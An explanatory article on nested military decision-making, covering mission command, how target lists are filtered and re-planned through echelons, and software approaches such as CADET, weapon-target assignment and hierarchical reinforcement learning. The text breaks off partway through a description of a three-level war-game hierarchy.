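# Nested decision-making in military AI: how subordinate units re-plan targets within a superior's intent

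## What does it mean for military decisions to be nested?

In nested military decision-making, each level of command makes its own plan and chooses its own targets within the mission and limits set by the level above. A general gives a division a task and the reason for it. The division's commander makes a plan and gives smaller tasks to the brigades, whose commanders do the same for the units below them, so the general does not decide which platoon attacks which building. Armies have used versions of this arrangement since the nineteenth century, with a human officer at every level. Software now does some of the planning, so the old argument about how far a subordinate may depart from an order also applies to machines.

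### The basic terms

An echelon is a level in the chain of command. In most Western armies the main echelons, from the top down, are the corps, division, brigade, battalion and company. A corps contains two or more divisions. A division has ten thousand or more soldiers, a brigade a few thousand, a battalion several hundred and a company about a hundred. An order from a corps commander therefore takes four handovers to reach a company.

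A mission is a task together with its purpose. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a design for planning software, gives the typical example of a battalion that seizes a named objective at six in the morning in order to prevent an enemy advance. The purpose matters most here because it gives the battalion a goal to pursue if the objective turns out to be worthless.

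Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the service's manual on command, says it should not be much longer than a brief paragraph. Commanders write it themselves and, where they can, deliver it face to face. It lets subordinates keep working towards the right result when the plan no longer fits the situation and no new order has come.

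Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom force may be used. They are separate from the commander's intent, so a subordinate may not carry out a plan that breaks them, even if it would achieve what the commander wants.

Mission command is a style of command in which superiors tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how.

### Four steps, repeated at every echelon

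Suppose a division commander wants to keep an enemy armoured reserve from reaching a port. She orders one of her brigades to cross a river on the reserve's route and hold the far bank. The brigade commander in turn needs a bridge. From the point of view of one of his battalions, the process runs like this:

1. The battalion commander receives a mission and a purpose: seize the bridge intact by dawn, so that the brigade can cross.
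2. She works out her own part. Some tasks are in the order. Others she has to infer, such as removing demolition charges, or dealing with the guns that cover the bridge, which become possible targets. Planners call these implied tasks.
3. She and her staff make a plan. They draw up several courses of action (candidate plans), play each one through against what the enemy will probably do, and she picks one.
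4. She issues smaller missions. One company is to silence the guns so that another can reach the bridge. Each company commander then starts again at the first step.

Orders get longer and more specific as they pass down the chain of command. Helmuth von Moltke, who headed the Prussian general staff in the later nineteenth century, held that higher authorities should write shorter and more general orders, and that each lower command should add whatever precision seems necessary (quoted in translation in Small Wars Journal). Under American field regulations of 1905, which the U.S. Army still quotes, an order should similarly contain whatever lies beyond the subordinate's own authority, and nothing else.

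Subordinates also send their plans back up to their superiors. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, telling him to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources for war. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan as soon as possible. Sherman replied six days later with his plan and restated the purpose in his own words, including keeping Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else. Grant could check from this reply that Sherman had understood him, which he could not have done from a simple acknowledgment of the order.

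### Why officers learn the intent of the two levels above them

The U.S. Army wants each commander's intent to fit within the intent of the commander two levels up, and it wants soldiers two levels down to be able to remember it. Park and colleagues likewise describe a brigade commander analysing the intent of both the division and the corps. The standard order form puts the issuing commander's intent in the execution paragraph and the intent of the next higher headquarters in the situation paragraph.

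A battalion officer may need to know the division's purpose as well as the brigade's. Suppose the battalion's mission is to keep the bridge intact so that the brigade can cross and hold the far bank, but the enemy reserve moves early and its tanks are approaching the far end an hour before dawn. The battalion's mission and the brigade's purpose are both reasons to leave the bridge standing, which could give the enemy a crossing. Only the division's purpose, keeping the reserve away from the port, is a reason to blow it up. An officer who knew only the brigade's purpose would have little reason to consider doing so. The same problem can arise in other operations, because a battalion's mission is part of the brigade's plan, and a surprise big enough to ruin the mission will often ruin the plan too.

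Re-planning means changing a plan during execution without a new order from above. The U.S. Army calls this disciplined initiative and makes it a duty. Subordinates weigh whether the change serves the higher commander's intent and whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, since another battalion may be counting on that bridge. They report first if there is time. If they cannot decide whether to ask or to seize a fleeting opportunity, they should act, as long as the action stays within the intent.

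### Prussian origins and a dispute about practice

The Germans called this style *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". The U.S. Army traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. The historian David Stahel, drawing on research by Stephan Leistenschneider, traces it instead to reforms that began in 1858, when a cabinet order warned superiors against intervening too soon. Moltke gave the best-known justification, that no plan holds with any certainty once an army has met the enemy's main force. German regulations adopted the principle in 1888, but officers kept arguing about it. According to Leistenschneider, its supporters only prevailed in time for the drill regulations of 1906.

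Historians also disagree about how consistently German officers practised mission command. At Königgrätz in 1866, Prince Frederick Charles attacked the Austrians on his own initiative and came close to disaster before the Crown Prince's army arrived. His attack can be read as mission command or as disobedience, and the historian Marco Sigg has remarked on how thin the line between the two was. Sigg studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found that independent action at the tactical level was the exception. Better communications and commanders who led from the front allowed close supervision. A German training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at about 5 per cent. Senior officers exceeded their orders more readily, which Sigg attributes partly to ambition and rivalry.

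American doctrine took up the idea of mission command from the 1980s, but there too practice has lagged. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* is harsher, and likens the top-down habits of current American doctrine to the French "methodical battle" of the Second World War. A planner meant to fit into "the way armies already work" could therefore follow either the written doctrine or the closer supervision that units often practise.

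### Detailed orders and command by negation

The opposite of mission command is the detailed order, in which the superior prescribes the method along with the result. Most orders fall between the two. The U.S. Army recommends tighter control when many units must coordinate closely, as in an air assault, and looser control in a pursuit. The need for control can also vary within an operation. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, but the ground fighting afterwards needs much less.

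Command by negation is a third arrangement, which the U.S. Navy developed in the 1980s. A ship's captain reports an intended action, marks the message UNODIR ("unless otherwise directed") and goes ahead. The superior steps in only to object.

Suppose a battalion must decide whether to blow up a bridge. Under detailed orders, it asks what to do and waits. Under command by negation, it radios that it will blow up the bridge in ten minutes unless someone objects. Under mission command, with the radio dead, it blows up the bridge and explains later. These styles overlap in practice. The U.S. Army, for example, tells subordinates to report wherever possible what they intend to do, and then to proceed unless their commander refuses permission.

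Communications explain much of the difference. Command by negation became practical across whole fleets once better networks let captains keep their superiors informed, and it works only while the reports get through and the superior has time to read them. The same flow of information also tempts senior officers to meddle. Mission command needs less contact during the fight because commanders have done much of the communicating beforehand. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) makes this argument for the U.S. Air Force. Because opponents are trying to disrupt the networks that American command depends on, it recommends that the force share information as widely as it can and leave decisions to subordinate commanders within their superiors' intent.

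### Three things that "nested" can mean

"Nested decision-making" does not appear to be a settled term in doctrine or the research literature. The U.S. Army uses the verb "nest" both for intents and for the way one manual fits with another. The word can refer to purposes, plans or decision cycles, and these meanings are easy to confuse.

Purposes nest when each is a means to the one above. The U.S. Army's *Decisive Force*, a manual on commanding a whole theatre of war, requires the theatre commander's intent to fit within the broader intent of the national leadership, which may have aims in a war beyond a military result.

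Plans are nested when each fills in part of a larger plan. Sherman's campaign against Johnston was one part of Grant's plan for all the Union armies to act together.

Decision cycles nest when each echelon observes, decides and acts at its own speed within the slower cycle of the echelon above. The usual model is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) developed by the American air force officer John Boyd. A company may complete a cycle in minutes, while a corps may take days. The Strategy Bridge essay objects to the attempt to build a single mechanised loop for all levels of an organisation, which would eliminate this nesting.

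When the battalion blows the bridge, it still serves the division's purpose but wrecks the brigade's plan, which needed the bridge. The difference in speed determines how long the brigade staff will keep planning a crossing that can no longer happen. J.F.C. Fuller, a British general whom the U.S. Army quotes, warned that without communication between front and rear, an army fights two battles, an actual one at the front and a "mythical headquarters battle".

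Nested decision-making requires each subordinate's purpose to serve the superior's. Subordinates must still be able to disrupt the superior's plan to some extent, because otherwise they would have very little to decide.

### When the subordinate is software

Mission command took shape around human subordinates. A *War on the Rocks* article bases its case for spreading authority downwards on the premise that people, not machines, will remain responsible for real-time choices about force. The Hudson Institute's *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare* instead proposes a force of many small, separable units under "human command with machine control", to give commanders more courses of action than they have today.

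The most important change comes at the second of the four steps, where the subordinate works out what the order requires. Park and colleagues propose that a language model extract the tasks from the text of the operation order. This seems plausible for the stated tasks, which are in the text. But Park and colleagues define the implied tasks as those the commander identifies by his or her own judgement. Finding them is interpretation, so a model that lists them is doing part of what the officer used to do. Their proposal is an untested design, so it offers no evidence on how well a model would do this.

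A written intent can be short because the reader supplies the rest. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two researchers on command, distinguish the explicit intent in the order from the implicit intent that everyone is expected to know already. For example, "Capture the hill" may imply "without flattening the village on it". Officers learn this implicit intent from years of shared training and from knowing the person who gave the order. A software planner has to get it from its training data, its instructions or whatever constraints someone thought to write down.

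Human officers act as their superiors intend less often than doctrine might suggest. Lawrence Shattuck and David Woods gave company commanders a battalion order that included the battalion commander's intent, then changed the situation and compared what they did with what the battalion commander had wanted. The two matched in 34 per cent of cases. A mismatch is not always a bad decision, since a company commander may find a good answer that the superior had not thought of. But since human officers differ from their superiors this often, it is hard to fault a machine merely for interpreting an order differently from the officer who wrote it.

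Much then depends on whether the software advises a commander or issues orders itself. In the design by Park and colleagues, it recommends a course of action and gives its reasons, and a human commander decides. An officer still reads the intent and can notice if the recommendation doesn't serve it. Software that accepts a mission and issues its own orders may act on a misreading. If it is told to seize a bridge "intact", it may treat the word as an absolute constraint and preserve a crossing for the enemy's tanks, or treat it as a preference and destroy a bridge that the brigade badly needs. If the next echelon down is also software, it will plan from whichever reading it receives, with no officer between the two to question the order.

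## How does a list of targets change as it passes down the chain of command?

A list of targets usually gets shorter on its way down the chain of command. Each headquarters removes targets that are unlawful or would not help the mission, keeps some for its own weapons and passes on the rest, often with restrictions. Units close to the enemy also see targets that the corps staff cannot, and ask for them to be added to the list. *Army Targeting* (2023), the U.S. Army's manual, describes targeting as a "top-down driven process with a substantial need for bottom-up refinement".

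American doctrine defines a target as a person, place or thing that performs a function for the enemy and that a commander is considering acting against. Its importance depends on what the commander wants to achieve, so a bridge that is vital to one mission can be irrelevant to another. NATO defines a target more broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means to create a particular effect. The United States reserves the right to follow its own doctrine when it takes part in NATO targeting.

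### The targeting process

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which has a 2026 revision, is the American doctrine for operations that involve more than one service. It has six phases, which can overlap:

1. The commander sets objectives and issues guidance, including which kinds of target matter most and who else may approve them.
2. Staffs develop targets. They study an enemy system, such as the fuel supply, and look for the parts whose loss would disrupt it. Intelligence agencies may vet a candidate, which means checking that a building really is what the file claims. A board then validates it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Units nominate validated targets for attack in a given period, and staffs rank the nominations.
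3. Planners match weapons or other means to each target and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves, amends or rejects the ranked list, and staffs assign forces to the targets on it.
5. Units plan their attacks in detail, confirm that each target is still valid and carry the attacks out.
6. Staffs assess the results and recommend whether to attack again.

Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that analysts could easily mistake for something else, or that may have both military and civilian uses, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. If an agency doubts a target's identification, the commander learns how uncertain it is, but she keeps the authority to attack and bears the risk.

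The U.S. Army compresses the process into four functions: decide, detect, deliver and assess. A brigade is realistically the lowest echelon with a formal targeting process. Battalions lack the staff to run their own cycle, so they nominate targets to the brigade and refine the targets it gives them. Joint staffs may spend weeks or months developing a target, while a unit in contact with the enemy may have minutes. Army validation is also simpler, since a commander only has to approve a target for the unit's list.

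The word "nominate" means something different at this level. An army unit nominates a target by asking a higher headquarters to attack it. If the headquarters agrees, it takes full responsibility for the target, including any further work to identify it.

### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

Staffs plan attacks on some targets in advance, which doctrine calls deliberate targeting. A scheduled target has a set time of attack. For an on-call target, staffs plan the attack but do not set a time, as with a missile launcher that a commander expects but has not yet located.

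Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, which come up too late for the normal planning cycle. Some are unscheduled, meaning the staff knew about them but had not planned to attack them in the current cycle, perhaps because they ranked too low. Others are unanticipated, meaning nobody knew about them or expected them to be there. An unscheduled target may already have passed validation, but someone must evaluate an unanticipated one from scratch before it can be approved.

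A brigade normally plans its targets 24 to 48 hours ahead, although it can run a new cycle every six to twelve hours if the fighting makes this necessary. Dynamic targeting usually covers the current 24 hours. Units find the target, fix its position, track it, decide whether and how to attack, attack, and assess the result. The same general standards of care apply as for planned targets, but there may be less information on file about the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider a target ready once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it.

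### How forty targets become five

In an invented example, a corps must stop supplies from crossing a river to enemy troops for 48 hours, so that one of its divisions can defeat those troops before more ammunition arrives. The corps staff begins with 40 candidate targets.

| Filter | Who applies it | What it takes out | Targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and the no-strike list | Corps targeting staff, with military lawyers | 6, including two hospitals and a mosque | 34 |
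| Relevance to the mission | Corps planners | 16, including a distant refinery | 18 |
| Allocation to units | Corps and division | 8, which go to other forces | 10 |
| Engagement authority | Division commander | 3, which need her approval | 7 |
| Reach and available means | Brigade artillery planners | 2, which are out of range | 5 |

Real staffs apply the filters in a less orderly way. When they validate a target, for instance, they check its legality and relevance together. The approval threshold in the example is invented. Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders can delegate or withhold approval, so the threshold can vary between operations.

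A no-strike list names places and objects that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. Staffs update it continuously. The brigade cannot put any of the six back on the target list because attacking it would be useful. Each target also needs its own legal check, because a place missing from the no-strike list may still be protected. For example, a farmhouse that nobody recorded may be a family's home.

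**Relevance to the mission.** The remaining 34 targets have passed the legal check, but attacking 16 of them would not stop supplies from crossing within 48 hours. Planners estimate how long the enemy would take to feel the loss, how much it holds in reserve and how quickly it could make repairs. The refinery is dropped because troops at the river can fight for days on fuel that has already left it. A road may also be dropped if engineers can fill a crater by evening. If the corps had to stop resupply for a month, the refinery might go back on the list.

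The U.S. Army distinguishes high-value targets, which the enemy commander needs in order to succeed, from high-payoff targets, whose loss would contribute significantly to the friendly plan. The refinery may well be a high-value target, but its loss would contribute little to the plan for this operation.

The corps keeps the road bridge for its own aircraft, gives seven other targets to units elsewhere, and gives the brigade ten targets in the brigade's own area. Corps and divisions can usually detect far more targets than their own weapons can attack, so staffs rank them. On the joint list, staffs also draw a "cut line" where they expect resources to run out. The line is an estimate, so forces may not attack every target above it and may attack some below it.

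**Engagement authority** is the power to approve an attack on a given target, assigned to a specified level of command. The division commander has kept that power for three of the brigade's ten targets. The first is an ammunition store beside a block of flats, where the expected civilian harm exceeds the limit she has set for the brigade. The second is a phone mast her own forces also use, and the third is a rail yard she wants intact for her own supplies.

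The mast and the rail yard are restricted targets, meaning they are valid targets with limits on what units may do to them. The brigade might be allowed to jam the mast, for example, but not to destroy it. A headquarters' restricted target list applies to every echelon below it, and a unit that wants to go beyond a restriction needs the approval of the headquarters that imposed it.

The ammunition store is a harder case because trained staff must use a standard method to estimate how many civilians an attack might hurt. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out using that estimate alone to decide whether to attack or to refer the decision upward. If the expected harm exceeds the criteria for the whole theatre of war, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Approval from above does not override the law, which requires reasonable precautions and forbids attacks whose expected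 civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

**Reach and available means.** The brigade's guns cannot reach a fuel point and a depot of bridging equipment on the far bank. In other cases the right ammunition may be missing, or the weapon may already be in use. The target's position must also be known accurately enough for the weapon. In a U.S. Army example, cannon can attack an enemy artillery battery if its position is known to within 150 metres, while attack aircraft need only a kilometre. A battery located to within 500 metres would therefore be a target for the aircraft but not yet for the guns. Reports that do not meet the standards for accuracy and timeliness describe only "suspected targets", which someone must confirm before any attack.

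That leaves the brigade with five targets it can attack on its own: an ammunition dump, two truck parks, a traffic control post and an air-defence radar. But only 22 of the original 40 have dropped out. The division can still approve the three it has held back, and the brigade can nominate the two beyond its range for air attack.

Each removal may be sensible by itself, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one seemingly isolated target from a list can make the whole list ineffective. In the example, the enemy might keep his troops supplied as long as the far-bank fuel point survives, whatever the brigade does to its five targets. The brigade's planners should tell their commander this. She can then look for another way to stop the fuel, settle for a smaller effect, accept that she will miss the objective in this cycle, or ask her superior to change the objective or the priorities.

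The brigade can spot this problem only if the list comes with a purpose. A unit may hit the right target at the right time and still fail if nobody has explained what the attack was supposed to achieve. According to the Field Artillery Association's *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC*, some American divisions also issue targeting tables that omit practical details, such as the event that should trigger an attack, the weapon's position or even the enemy's approximate location. A basic format that platoons use can match weapons to targets better than these tables do.

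### The bridge falls and a ferry appears

Suppose corps aircraft destroy the road bridge on the first night. By morning a brigade drone has spotted military trucks boarding a car ferry three kilometres downstream. The ferry is within range of the brigade's guns but is not on anyone's list. The division's order lets the brigade choose among its five targets and rearrange them, but not add new ones.

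The brigade can make several changes without asking. It can save ammunition by leaving the traffic control post alone, because the post directed vehicles onto a bridge that no longer exists. It can move one of the two truck parks to the top of its list because that one is on the road to the ferry. It can also keep the drone over the ferry, work out the ferry's exact position, look for civilians on board and get the guns ready, since none of these steps commits anyone to an attack.

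The brigade needs the division's approval to attack the ferry. Nobody has validated it as a target, and a car ferry may be carrying civilian passengers as well as trucks. The division may also know something that the brigade does not, such as a plan to capture and use the ferry. The division also keeps control of the three targets it held back, even if attacking the ammunition store now looks useful.

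The corps commander wanted to stop supplies from crossing the river, and destroying the bridge was only one way to do that, so her intent also covers the ferry. The brigade can infer that the ferry matters, but the intent alone does not authorize the brigade to sink it. Even under mission command, a superior can withhold approval for particular attacks.

If the ferry had already been on the approved list but ranked too low to make the plan, it would instead be an unscheduled target. Staff would have checked its function and legal status in advance, so the brigade would mainly have to confirm that nothing had changed. If the ferry were out of range, the brigade would refer the target to the division for immediate attack by other means.

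### Choosing, reordering and adding are different permissions

Permission to "re-plan targets" could mean permission to choose from an approved list, reorder it, or add to it. A superior can grant any of these without the others, and each carries different risks.

**Choosing** means deciding which approved targets to attack and with what. Since someone has already validated every target on the list, a bad choice will often just waste ammunition or fail to stop the supplies. But validation can go out of date, for example if refugees have moved into the truck park overnight. The U.S. Army wants units to revisit vetting and validation when new intelligence arrives or the situation changes.

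**Reordering** can put other units at risk, because they may be relying on the original sequence. A target's priority is different from its place in the sequence. The air-defence radar may be the least valuable of the five targets, but if aircraft are due to attack the bridging depot at noon, the brigade has to deal with the radar before then. If it moves the truck park ahead of the radar, the pilots may be shot down. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that forces might not attack targets in the listed order, but expect targeting staff to help evaluate how the changes affect the wider effort.

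**Adding** a target exposes to attack people or places that nobody higher up has considered. A commander can still delegate this, and one way is to describe the permitted targets instead of naming them. In the example, the division could have told the brigade in advance that it may attack any vessel carrying military supplies across a given stretch of the river in the next 48 hours, provided no civilians are on board. The brigade could then act before the ferry left, but it would have to decide for itself whether the ferry fitted the description. With a list of named targets, somebody higher up has already made most of that judgement.

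The same distinction applies to software. A program that may only choose from the brigade's five targets has to rank them and detect when one has changed, while a program that may add targets by description has to identify a supply ferry and establish that it has no passengers on board.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff use a related method for time-sensitive targets, which are so dangerous or so fleeting that a commander will divert forces from other tasks to attack them. Only the joint force commander, who leads the whole operation, may designate a target or set of targets as time-sensitive. But she sets the criteria and procedures in advance, and can give subordinate headquarters the authority to carry out the attack. The aim is to make as many decisions as possible beforehand, so that an on-scene commander who knows the intent can act quickly.

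Officers disagree about how much of the power to approve attacks should rest with senior commanders. In the Marine Corps Gazette (2021), Colonel Mark Boone complained that two decades of counter-insurgency had moved decisions on lethal attacks from captains to colonels, and that seeking approval up the chain used up precious time. He wanted battalions, companies and sometimes even squads to hold approval authority. His article is one officer's opinion and includes no measurements of the delay. He partly blamed the shift on strict efforts to avoid civilian casualties, which many commanders would consider a good reason to keep some decisions at a higher level.

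Boone does not distinguish between the permissions, though his case is stronger for some than for others. Letting a captain choose among approved targets saves time at fairly little risk to civilians, as long as he checks that the targets are still valid. Letting him add a car ferry to the list also saves time, but he may then be the only person who checks it for passengers.

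## How can software divide a mission among levels and re-plan it?

Software can divide a mission by using stored rules to break it into smaller tasks, by calculating which unit should attack which target, by learning from simulated battles, or by having a language model give tasks to other programs. Each method has worked to some degree in published research. But most of the experiments test the original plan and provide little evidence about changes during a fight, and hierarchies of planners have sometimes lost to a single set of simple rules.

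### Nesting as an optimisation problem

The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), an American study of how to simulate soldiers' decisions, describes a plan as a sequence of permitted actions that leads from the current situation to a goal, a form that suits a computer. One unit's planned tasks become its subordinates' goals, so every echelon can plan in the same way for its own goals.

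Mathematically, this is a chain of optimisation problems. Number the echelons from the top, so that in the earlier example of the river crossing the corps is 1, the division 2 and the brigade 3. Echelon k looks for the plan p that

maximises Vₖ(p), subject to p ∈ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ

Vₖ(p) measures how well plan p achieves the mission echelon k received. C₁ is the set of plans that respect the corps's limits, C₂ is the set of plans that respect the division's, and so on down to echelon k. The symbol ∩ means that the plan must belong to all of these sets. In the river example, the no-strike list helps define C₁, the division's ban on destroying the phone mast helps define C₂, and the range of the brigade's guns helps define C₃.

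A new limit can only remove plans, so the brigade cannot undo a restriction from above. However, a plan that obeys every limit may still not be useful, because V₃ differs from V₁. If the brigade's software scores plans by the number of trucks destroyed, the brigade may shell truck parks all day without breaking a rule, while a ferry keeps the enemy supplied and the corps fails in its mission.

The limits also determine how much freedom a subordinate has. If a superior turns every detail of her plan into a limit, the subordinate has only one plan to follow, which amounts to a detailed order. Under mission command, the superior sets few enough limits that the subordinate can choose among many plans.

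Few planners look for the best possible plan. The National Research Council cites research in which officers tended to develop one idea until it failed before turning to another. When staffs did produce three courses of action, officers sometimes called them "the 'best', the 'look-alike', and the 'throw-away'". Much planning software also stops at a plan that is good enough.

Planning also differs between echelons. A platoon leader mostly plans routes and may have minutes to do it. From company to brigade, the main difficulty is timing units' actions. Divisions and corps must think more about supplies and may spend weeks planning. Park and colleagues would therefore give each echelon a different simulation. A corps or division simulation would move whole battalions and companies as single pieces, while a battalion simulation would show individual weapons. Each unit would also have to stay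 inside its assigned zone, another inherited limit.

### When to re-plan, and when to ask

According to the National Research Council, a unit should re-plan when events depart from the plan by more than some threshold, or when it sees a chance to do better than planned. The council's study found that army doctrine seemed to cover re-planning less thoroughly than planning before a battle.

The threshold for re-planning is hard to choose, because a low one changes the orders too often for neighbouring units to rely on them, while a high one makes the new plan come too late. *Agent-Based Decision Making for Integrated Air Defense System* (Das and Mukherjee, 2019) gives a simple example from a simulated air-defence network. A program compares the number of aircraft that a radar detects at successive moments. If the number changes by less than half, the program does nothing. If it changes by between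 half and three-quarters, the program treats this as enemy jamming and starts changing the radar's frequencies. Above three-quarters, it switches the radar off. This rule would also switch off the radar if a raid grew from four aircraft to eight, even if nobody was jamming it.

Once something triggers re-planning, the formal statement helps show who should do it. If a good enough plan still exists within the inherited limits, the brigade can adopt it without asking. If no plan satisfies every limit, the brigade has to ask the division to lift a limit or change the mission. The brigade also has to report to the division if even the best permitted plan would not achieve the purpose. For example, it might be able to hit all five of its targets, but supplies would still cross by ferry. The division then has to solve the same problem within its own limits, and may have to take it to the corps.

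This only works if the limits include whatever other units are relying on. For example, if the order to the software doesn't mention the aircraft due at noon, the software could delay the attack on the air-defence radar until the afternoon without breaking any limit.

### Expanding tasks by stored rules

An early program for dividing missions was CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, which researchers developed for the U.S. Army around 2000. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, describe how it turned a commander's rough concept into a detailed plan for a brigade or division. An officer entered between two and twenty high-level tasks, along with the units, the terrain and the enemy's likely actions. The program then worked as follows:

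1. It took the most important and most tightly constrained tasks and used stored rules to break them into smaller ones. A rule for laying a minefield, for example, added a move if the unit was too far away and a resupply if it had too few mines.
2. It scheduled the new tasks and gave them to available units. A timing rule might require a unit to start seizing an objective between 30 minutes and two hours before it started to secure it.
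3. It chose routes and estimated casualties, fuel and ammunition.
4. It added a likely enemy reaction and a response to it. If one unit had to pass through another's lines, a rule looked for enemy artillery within range, added a bombardment to the plan and then assigned guns to fire back. The program stopped there, because a further round would have been too speculative to help.
5. It repeated the process with the next ten to twenty tasks, until the plan had as many as 500 actions.

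The whole expansion took about 20 seconds on a laptop.

Many planning programs respond to a contradiction by backtracking, which means undoing an earlier choice and trying another. CADET usually finished the plan instead, highlighted the conflicts and left them to the officer. Kott and colleagues explain that officers often knew a way around the problem or were willing to accept the risk, and that a conflict often meant the original concept needed changing. Rearranging small tasks could not fix a bad concept, so the problem had to go back to the person who wrote it.

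The researchers compared CADET's plans with those human staffs had made for five brigade scenarios from army exercises. Nine officers graded the plans without knowing where they came from. The researchers had added human-looking spelling mistakes to half the computer's plans and removed the mistakes from half the human ones. CADET averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human staffs 4.4, both a little below the 5 that the instructions set as the typical quality of current army work.

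Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET performed about as well as the staffs. But the standard deviation was about 2.0, and with only nine judges grading four plans each, the test could easily have missed a real difference. A retired officer had also corrected 2 or 3 per cent of CADET's entries, and humans had written the underlying concepts.

The evidence on speed is stronger. CADET's plans took about 0.4 person-hours each, compared with an estimated 16 for plans made by people. The human figure comes from the recollections of people who had attended similar exercises, and the CADET figure leaves out the time needed to enter the concept. But the gap is fortyfold, so both figures could be well off and CADET would still be faster.

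Officers had trouble reading CADET's plans, even though they used the army's usual chart of units and times. Kott and colleagues suspect that such a chart works well as shorthand for one's own reasoning but explains someone else's poorly. This could matter a good deal to a reader who has to carry out or change the plan.

CADET did not re-plan during a battle. An officer could edit the concept and run the program again, but Kott and colleagues list continuous re-planning among the remaining gaps.

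### Assigning weapons to targets

CADET looked for a suitable unit for each task, without searching for the best allocation overall. Operations researchers treat that search as a problem in its own right, the weapon-target assignment problem. In its standard form, the planner chooses the values of xᵢⱼ that

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

In this formula:

- i stands for a unit and j for a target.
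- Vⱼ is the value of target j.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that unit i destroys target j if it attacks.
- xᵢⱼ is 1 if unit i attacks target j, and 0 if it does not.
- ∏ᵢ means "multiply over all units". The product is the probability that target j survives every attack on it, assuming that one attack's success does not affect another's.
- Σⱼ means "add up over all targets", so the total is the expected value of whatever is left standing.

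If each unit can attack only once, its x values must add up to 1 or less. Inherited limits are easy to include. For example, if the brigade may not attack the phone mast, every x for the mast is 0.

Suppose two gun batteries can each fire at an ammunition dump worth 10 or a truck park worth 6, and each has a 0.6 chance of destroying whatever it attacks. If both fire at the dump, it survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the expected value destroyed is 10 × 0.84 = 8.4. If they split, the expected value destroyed is (10 × 0.6) + (6 × 0.6) = 9.6. The expected value left standing, which the formula uses, is 7.6 if both fire at the dump and 6.4 if they split.

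A battery planning alone would choose the dump, because 60 per cent of 10 is more than 60 per cent of 6. If both batteries do this, they get the worse result. The second battery adds only 2.4 at the dump, because its fire matters only if the first battery fails, but it would add 3.6 at the truck park. Each battery's choice makes sense on its own and stays within the superior's limits. To avoid the waste, a superior has to assign the targets, or at least one battery has to know what the other is doing.

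One simple remedy is to forbid two units from attacking the same target. Das and Mukherjee build this rule into their simulated air-defence system. A local command centre ranks groups of incoming aircraft, partly by how close they are to the places it is defending, and sends the nearest available interceptor, with no more than one per target. The rule would help the two batteries in the example, but it would hurt them if the truck park were worth only 3. Splitting their fire would then destroy an expected value of 7.8, while firing together at the dump would still destroy 8.4. With these probabilities, firing together is better whenever the truck park is worth less than 4.

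Choosing the nearest interceptor is also a shortcut, and it may use up the only aircraft that could have reached a different target. Shortcuts are tempting because the number of possible assignments grows very fast. Ten units that can each attack any one of ten targets can be assigned in ten billion ways. Das and Mukherjee's network has several levels of command, but they built programs for only the radar and the local centre, so they didn't test how a whole hierarchy would divide the targets.

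The two batteries can do even better if one fires at the dump while the other waits to see the result. If the dump is destroyed, the second battery fires at the truck park. If not, it fires at the dump. The expected value destroyed rises from 9.6 to 6 + (0.6 × 3.6) + (0.4 × 6) = 10.56. This gain comes entirely from re-planning, and it depends on an accurate report arriving before the trucks leave.

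The standard formula adds up the targets' values as if they were independent, which is often wrong. In the river example, destroying either the bridge or the ferry achieves little if the other still works. A more elaborate formula can include such connections, but somebody has to know about them and write them in.

### Learning from simulated battles

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The method works poorly for large battles, which have too many possible situations to explore and may give a reward only at the end. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the problem between one program that learns to set tasks and others that learn to carry them out.

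*Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024) describes an early method for dividing a task among levels, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton called feudal reinforcement learning. Managers set tasks for sub-managers and reward them for completing those tasks, even if the tasks do not help the levels above. Sub-managers are not given their own manager's task. This arrangement lets the lower levels become competent while their managers are still making mistakes. In a maze test, the feudal system learned much faster than an ordinary reinforcement learning system.

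The U.S. Army, by contrast, tells officers the intent of the two levels above them. If a feudal program replaced the battalion at the bridge, it would be rewarded for keeping the bridge intact and would have no information that could suggest blowing it up. Black acknowledges part of this drawback. A sub-manager that knew the higher task could sometimes bypass its manager, but it would then have to take in as much of the situation as a single program doing the whole job.

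Black, a U.S. Marine Corps officer, built a three-level hierarchy for his doctoral dissertation. It plays a war game on a board of 20 by 20 hexagons, in which each side scores points by damaging the enemy and holding cities. The levels work like this:

1. A commander program divides the board into nine parts, picks one and marks out an area of 10 by 10 hexagons around it. It chooses again every 40 phases, where a phase is one side's turn and a game lasts 80.
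2. Each manager program under that commander does the same inside the area and passes down a smaller one, of 5 by 5. It chooses again once all its units have reached their area.
3. Each operator program controls one unit. It moves the unit to the area and then manoeuvres or attacks there, choosing afresh every turn.

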